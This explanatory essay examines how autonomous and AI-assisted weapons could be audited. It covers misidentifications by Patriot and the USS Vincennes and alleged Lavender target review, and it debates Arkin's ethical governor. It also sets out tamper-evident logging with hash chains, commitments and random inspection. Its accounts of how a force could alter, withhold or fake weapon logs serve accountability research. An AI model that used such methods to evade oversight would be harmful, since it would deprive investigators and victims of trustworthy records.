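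An assertion such as "no friendly reply" would look the same whether the target was an enemy missile, a friendly aircraft had a broken transponder, or the battery lacked the right codes. To distinguish these cases, a log would need to list each mode the crew tried, the codes available and the response.

The log would also need to record the classification over time. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A single entry reading "anti-radiation missile" would not show that the label depended on one stage of the descent.

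British investigators also had the Tornado's wreckage and accident data recorder. Fogarty's team had neither for Flight 655 and had to request such evidence from Iran through diplomatic channels. When the victim is an enemy or a civilian, the attacker's sensor records may be the main evidence available.

### Warnings that existed before the war

Patriot's computer classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report on how the system's design and training affected its operators. Tests before the war had found that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but developers had not fully fixed the problem, and information about it had not reached operator training.

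A log of the F/A-18 attack could have recorded the wrong label, but operators could have learned from the test reports not to trust it. An ethical governor's log would be more useful if it linked each identification to the known faults of the software version that produced it. For example, if testers had found that a classifier often confused aircraft with missiles at a certain speed, the log entry could include that warning while operators still had time to check the identification.

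Control officers' training made such checks harder. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that the officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed in Patriot's friendly-fire incidents. Its full report is classified, and the public summary does not make clear which records were missing. The summary identifies poor transponder performance, weak links between air-defence systems and largely automatic operation as problems.

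The board recommended giving operators more control. That makes sense for Patriot, but people can also make errors that the computer has not, as when the *Vincennes* crew reported that an aircraft was descending while the radar showed it climbing. A more specific safeguard would be software that compares a person's report with the sensor data before firing. It could have warned the *Vincennes* crew of the mismatch, but it would have helped less with the Tornado, whose flight data fitted the computer's overly broad definition of a missile.

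### Two shootdowns, three possible error rates

Patriot is unusual because there are public figures for its successes as well as its failures. US units made 11 engagements during the invasion, as Hawley reports. Nine were successful attacks on ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so the share of mistaken engagements was:

**2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18%**

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights. Measured against those, the rate was:

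**2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005%, or about 1 in 20,500 flights**

Both figures are correct. The first measures how often a Patriot launch was a mistake, and the second measures the risk to a friendly flight. They differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, a greater imbalance than in the hypothetical crowd of 1,000 people.

The 18% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 11 engagements. Even if those engagements were independent and typical, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

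Neither figure is the computer's error rate, because calculating that rate would require a record of everything the computer examined, not only the launches. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

Lavender raises the same questions about people on the ground, but the evidence is much weaker because it comes mainly from anonymous testimony. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on the system in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the military had used Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza, and that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war.

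According to these sources, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If the same error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. The report does not establish how many people on the list the military attacked, so this figure is not an estimate of how many it attacked by mistake.

The 90% figure also depends on what counted as a correct answer. The sources said the check was for affiliation with an armed group, but someone can be affiliated with Hamas without being a lawful target. The sample would need a record of how the reviewers classified police officers, civil defence workers and others whose status was disputable.

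One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. That check could reveal that the system had listed a woman by mistake, but not that it had listed a civilian man. A log entry that read "human approval: yes" would be accurate whether the man was a combatant or a civilian.

Abraham's sources described errors involving people who shared a name or nickname with a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. To reveal the phone error, a log would need the date of each piece of evidence linking the phone to its user, so that an analyst could see that the suspicious calls came before the phone changed hands. Neither the final score nor a rule requiring a score above a threshold would show this.

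The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the legal definitions and the military's own restrictions.

Records could help settle this dispute. Time stamps could show how long analysts spent on each name, and access records could show which intelligence they opened. Researchers could check the 10% figure against the original sample, with its answers and the reasons for them. None of these records appears to be public, and no independent body appears to have checked the claims against them. The reported error rate and review time therefore remain allegations, although they are detailed and come from several people who said they had direct experience of the system.

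### Newer systems, but no public logs

Public evidence from recent AI-assisted targeting is also limited. A 2026 policy paper by ARI, an American advocacy group, cites reports that US forces used the language model Claude within the Maven Smart System, a military platform for analysing intelligence, during that year's war with Iran. The paper also mentions documented targeting errors in the same operations, but does not establish that the software caused any particular one.

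An outdated map, a false output from the model and a human mistake could all lead to a strike on the wrong building. To determine which caused it, investigators would need to know whether the software proposed the target, which information it used and what the analyst checked before approving it.

ARI contrasts modern machine learning with Aegis and Patriot, which run older, rule-based software that engineers can trace after an accident. Traceability is an advantage, but the Patriot inquiries suggest it is not enough, because engineers can follow a rule from input to output only if someone has saved the input.

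The group also proposes that US law guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. This might prevent some purely automatic approvals, but the Patriot crew had about a minute, and the reported Lavender review lasted 20 seconds. A log that recorded only the length of a review would not show whether the reviewer had seen anything that could expose a mistake.

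Deveraux notes that the Pentagon's policy already calls for autonomous weapons that the relevant personnel can audit. There appears to be no public log from an autonomous drone strike that would show how well such auditing works in combat, nor one from the Russian drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

Such logs may be hard to preserve. ARI considers autonomy most useful where jamming has cut a weapon's link to its operators. A drone that explodes on its target in that situation cannot transmit its images and classifications first, so the only copy may be in the wreckage.

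## Can outsiders trust a record kept by the armed force itself?

If a recorder survives a strike, the armed force that carried out the strike usually owns it. That force decides what the recorder stores, who can read it and whether outsiders see the contents.

Such records can still be accurate. The US Navy's tapes from the *Vincennes* contradicted the Pentagon's first public account, and the Pentagon released the findings. But the world already knew that an airliner had gone down, so the Pentagon could hardly have stayed silent. None of the records that could settle the dispute over Lavender appears to be public.

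Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who spent more than a decade as a software developer, saw a conflict of interest in Arkin's design. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he calls the comparison with Watt's governor "dangerously misleading".

### Would an army want its governor to work?

The owner of a steam engine has good reason to maintain its governor, because an engine that runs too fast can tear itself apart. An army at war, however, may prefer its weapon unrestrained, because a blocked attack can let an enemy escape. Matthias argues that this clash of interests makes effective control impossible in Arkin's proposed design.

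Arkin's safeguards, such as two-key permission and override notices to lawyers, make it harder for one officer to loosen the restraints alone. But the officers and lawyers all belong to the same armed force, so if the whole command wanted a rule removed, it could supply both keys. The only outsiders in the design are the international authorities who would also receive override notices, but a change of settings before the mission would not trigger a notice.

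"Impossible" is still too strong, because armies have their own reasons to obey the law, including discipline, the support of allies and the risk of prosecution. US forces held fire at the Afghan funeral in 2006 without software to stop them. But the clash is likely to be sharpest when a target is valuable and many civilians are nearby, which is also when an honest record matters most. Matthias's objection is therefore a good reason to keep part of the record outside the force's control.

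### Correction, conscience and refusal

Watt's governor uses negative feedback to correct deviations from a desired speed. Matthias objects that the comparison makes ethics look like the same kind of task, with a controller correcting deviations from a "reference ethical action". He thinks this misdescribes moral behaviour and overlooks the role of conscience and dissent.

This criticism fits the name better than the mechanism. The Georgia Tech governor applies rules and doesn't measure how far a proposal is from the right action. The ethical adaptor is closer to a feedback loop, but it compares the outcome only with the governor's damage estimate. If the governor estimated that a strike would kill ten civilians and it killed ten, the adaptor would register no error.

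The point about dissent is harder to answer. In a German-language interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias cited Germans who refused orders under the Third Reich and soldiers who refused to shoot at fellow citizens during the Arab Spring. He argued that programmable killer robots would have obeyed any order, however immoral.

Arkin's governor would block an order to attack the funeral, but it can refuse only on grounds that somebody has encoded. A regime planning a massacre could leave out the relevant prohibition or define the victims as combatants. The log would then contain an order, a target identified as legitimate and no broken rule. A soldier who refused to take part could later testify that the order was wrong, but the governor would have no refusal to record. Outsiders would have to inspect the rules and the definitions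 behind them to find the problem.

### Law, orders and morality

Matthias also criticizes the design for mixing up laws, the rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. The laws of war bind both sides, while rules of engagement come from one side's commanders. An attack that both allow may still violate moral rules, including philosophers' principles of just war.

In his interview with Reisener and Lehr, Matthias takes an example from the rules of engagement for the Kosovo conflict, which Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target when it flies inside enemy territory. Matthias reads the second rule as covering civil airliners too, so that it contradicts the first. He concludes that rules of engagement are unsuitable as a binding standard of conduct.

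The contradiction would not by itself make the Georgia Tech governor shoot down an airliner. In that design, one prohibition that applies outweighs any number of obligations, and a rule that makes a target legitimate does not oblige the robot to fire. The airliner would be safe as long as the system recognised it as civilian, which the crew of the USS Vincennes failed to do when they mistook Flight 655 for a military aircraft.

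The governor's databases also separate law from orders better than the objection suggests, because each rule has a field for its origin. The word "ethical" causes more of the confusion. Arkin told Weng that an ethical robot complies with people's ethical and social norms, in accordance with international law in some cases and national or local law in others. But when the governor blocks an attack outside a kill zone, it may only be enforcing an order about where to fight. If an army published 50 suppressions as proof of its robots' ethics, 45 of them could be of this kind. Outsiders could tell the difference only if the published record included the origin of each rule.

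### Who writes the rules, and who reads the code?

Matthias's last objection is the political one that experiments with "moral" robot controllers could regulate the battlefield ad hoc, beyond public scrutiny and democratic control. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), whose co-authors include Matthias and Winfield, makes a similar point about coded ethics in general. Whoever picks the principles also settles long-standing philosophical disputes, and the code usually captures only one of an abstract term's possible meanings.

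Charisi and colleagues suggest that governments could take the lead, citing the German transport ministry's plan for a policy on driverless cars. Under the planned policy, a car should damage property rather than injure people and must not classify people by age or size. The public can debate such a policy before the cars reach the road.

In the interview, Matthias said a secret circle of military officials writes the rules of engagement, and only a few developers know what the code will do in an emergency. He asked whether the enemy, who has an interest in moral treatment, could inspect the code. He wanted the whole program to be open to the public and under democratic control, with independent third parties designing the moral modules.

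Arkin's group made its rules readable, but mainly to operators, commanders and military lawyers. Charisi and colleagues list three groups who need confirmation that a machine behaves ethically: its developers, its users and owners, and regulators and insurers. The list, which they say may need refining, obviously omits the people a weapon might kill.

If the force published everything, an enemy could learn the exact distance at which the cemetery rule applies and gather just inside it. The force could partly solve this by separating the rules by origin. The laws of war are already public, so it could publish the formulas it uses to encode them and keep its distances, kill zones and rules of engagement secret. Independent lawyers with security clearance could check the secret part.

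Matthias also told the interviewers that Arkin's reports of success were unsurprising because the US Army had funded the work. This funding is a reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't show that the reports were wrong.

He conceded that machines have one advantage over human offenders, because reprogramming can reliably prevent a specific fault from recurring, while five years in prison may not change a person. But someone has to find the fault first, and the people responsible for it must not be able to alter the evidence.

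### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and the robot's relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened. In a robot with an ethical governor, it would also store the governor's internal states.

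In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and others published a draft open standard for a device or software module that securely records a social robot's sensor data, motor actions and control software's decisions. Investigators could use the data after accidents and near misses. A suppression is a kind of near miss, so this approach would preserve events that a record of completed strikes omits.

In the cemetery case, a black box could have saved the evidence blackboard from every cycle, along with the target information behind it.

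The draft standard is for social robots, such as companions in care homes. Like an armed force, a care home may want to hide an accident, but the police, a regulator or a court can usually demand its records. Flight recorders are trustworthy partly because airlines don't investigate their own crashes alone. A military version would need similar outside investigators, or some way to show outsiders that nobody had changed the data since the strike.

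### How a hash reveals a later change

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit value. The same file always gives the same value, changing one letter gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same value.

A recorder can link its entries by including each hash in the calculation of the next:

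**hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)**

Here eₙ is the nth entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The final hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

Suppose a drone's log has 100 entries, and entry 41 shows that two officers forced an attack near a cemetery. That evening, the force sends the hash of entry 100 to an outside body. A year later, someone deletes the override from entry 41. When investigators recalculate the chain, every hash from entry 41 onward changes, so the hash of entry 100 no longer matches the one the outside body holds.

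The outside copy of the hashes is essential because a force with the only copy could alter entry 41 and recalculate the later hashes in less than a second. Even with an outside copy, the force could edit an entry before sending its hash. A drone could reduce this risk by transmitting a hash every minute during the mission. At 32 bytes, a hash may get through a connection too poor for video. If the drone then exploded, the hash could authenticate a record recovered from the wreckage, but couldn't replace one that had burned.

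A digital signature adds evidence of who sealed an entry. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the secret key never leaves a protected chip inside the drone, a valid signature shows that this chip signed the entry.

### Why a sealed record can still be false

Neither hashes nor signatures can show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If a classifier mislabels a farmer as a combatant, the hash preserves the label "combatant". A dishonest force could also connect the signing chip to a simulator and obtain valid signatures for a battle that never happened.

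Sealing a false entry is still useful because it fixes what the system or its operators claimed before anyone knew the outcome. If the log described the target as a gathering of soldiers, the force could not later present a new sealed entry calling it a weapons store without investigators noticing that the reason had changed.

A hash chain can reveal that someone deleted an entry after the force had deposited the hash, but not that the recorder never stored an event. The recorder could write a numbered entry every second, even when nothing happens, so that switching it off leaves a gap. Investigators could also count the weapons. If a drone took off with four missiles and landed with two, a log with only one launch is incomplete.

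A force could run two recorders and show investigators the more flattering log. To prevent this, the outside body would have to register one recorder for each weapon before the mission and accept hashes only from that recorder.

### Checking a record without revealing everything

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed sealed records as a way to verify a ban on autonomous weapons. The records would let a state prove that a human had controlled each attack. The state would store the evidence for every engagement, seal it cryptographically, and keep the contents secret unless inspectors had reason to examine a particular attack. The inspectors could then check the evidence against the seal.

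This deals with part of Matthias's first objection, because the state could no longer rewrite an inconvenient record unnoticed. It could still refuse to open the record, but inspectors would know that the state was withholding it.

A plain hash may not keep a short entry secret, however. Suppose an entry contains only a verdict, one of 10,000 map squares and the time of day to the second. The number of possible entries is:

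**2 × 10,000 × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 billion**

A computer that tested ten million possibilities a second could try them all in about three minutes and find the one that matched the hash. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random number, r, before it seals entry e:

**c = H(r ‖ e)**

The state publishes c and keeps r secret until it opens the record. Before then, nobody can guess the entry, because they would have to guess r as well.

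If the recorder seals each field separately, the state could open some fields and not others. Inspectors could see the assertions and the list of active rules, and work out whether any prohibition was true, without learning how sharp the drone's camera was. They could then check much of how the governor had used its rules, but not whether the man in the picture was holding a rifle or an umbrella. For that, they would need the picture or somebody they trusted to examine it, so checking the identification is much harder to reconcile with military secrecy.

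### What armed forces have to record now

American policy requires weapons that people can audit, but it does not expressly require a log of every action a governor permits or suppresses. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand and audit, a requirement Deveraux still cited in 2026. Those personnel need not include anyone outside the Pentagon. The Pentagon's 2020 traceability principle for AI covers development methods, data sources and design documents. A manufacturer might satisfy both with excellent design documents and little evidence of what a weapon did on a given day.

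International talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, have produced no clearer duty. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, does not expressly require logging a weapon's decisions. Under its nearest provision, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war.

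An investigation needs evidence, so this provision arguably implies some kind of record. But the mechanisms are internal and apply only after an incident. The duty would not normally cover a suppression, or a mistaken strike that nobody had recognised as a possible violation. Other parts of the draft would create useful records. They say states should review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets, and should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention. A log of settings would be one way to show compliance.

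The experts revised the text several times in 2026. In a statement on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep provisions that would make the weapons "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable". According to a United Nations transcript, Australia's delegate told the group that suitable terms had been hard to find because the words have separate technical meanings. "Traceable", for instance, could mean either that someone can link a strike to a commander or that someone can follow the software's decision back to a sensor reading.

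UNODA (2026) lists a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before the group adopted its final report by consensus. According to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been dropped. The group's chair told the same meeting that the final text requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects and includes measures on responsibility and accountability, but his summary did not mention logs.

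Some states do not want the agreed wording to create new duties. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standards beyond existing law. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Under that approach, each state would presumably also decide what to record.

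At the review conference in November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, and the experts may recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The states did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's First Committee a month earlier. The convention decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

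The reported terms contain no duty to record anything, and the new work may last until 2028. Anews also reports that procedural disputes stopped the conference from reviewing how states apply the existing convention. This is a poor sign for any recording duty that relied on states to check one another's compliance.

Guidance for civilian AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, is more direct about audit trails. A companion report to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing agents' risks, including auditability, traceable identity, legibility and human oversight. Traceable identity means that people can link an action to a particular agent. In a swarm of ten drones, an investigator would need the same link to learn which drone had selected the target and which had only relayed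 its message.

Bengio and colleagues caution that practice is less developed for systems with several agents. They note that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which can make the oversight hard for people to verify. An army that used software to review millions of log entries would face the same difficulty. The document is a non-binding scientific consensus, and its principles are not specific to weapons.

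### The minimum record

Even a perfectly sealed log is of little use if it omits the necessary data. The following contents would be a reasonable minimum for checking both how the governor used its rules and how the system identified the target:

| Contents | What an investigator could do with them |
|---|---|
| Weapon's identity, entry number, time and position | Link the entry to one weapon and notice gaps |
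| The controller's original proposal | Compare what the robot proposed with what the governor permitted |
| Sensor data for the target and its surroundings, including earlier looks | Check the identification and search for civilians the system missed |
| Every classification, with its score, threshold and software version | Rerun the classifier and look for known faults |
| Source and time of maps and outside intelligence | Find outdated, mistaken or duplicated information |
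| All evidence assertions, with the inputs behind each | Find the point at which a false statement entered the process |
| All rules, active and inactive, with their formulas and origins | Check the code against the law and switch off one rule at a time |
| Mission settings, and who changed them | Detect a lowered threshold or a raised necessity level |
| Results of all tests, including those after the first failure | Tell whether another obstacle would also have stopped the attack |
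| Weapons and release positions considered, with damage estimates | Check the search for a proportionate attack |
| Verdict, human commands, information on the operator's screen and final permission | Separate the governor's decision from the operator's |
| Weapons released and damage observed | Compare the log with the physical result |

An investigator would also need a working copy of the software, because a list of formulas isn't enough to repeat the search for a weapon.

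Storage should not be a serious obstacle. If the governor ran once a second for ten hours and each entry took 5 kilobytes, the entries would fill 180 megabytes. Video at 5 megabits a second would add 22.5 gigabytes, and the total would fit on an ordinary memory card. Data from several high-resolution sensors would take far more space, but the recorder could reduce this by keeping the full data only for the minutes around each proposed attack.

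Outsiders should be able to open some records at random, including those of attacks that nobody has complained about. Otherwise a force could take care over the few records it expected them to request. If 5% of the records were false and inspectors opened 60 at random, the chance that their sample included at least one false record would be:

**1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%**

They would still need independent evidence to recognise it as false.
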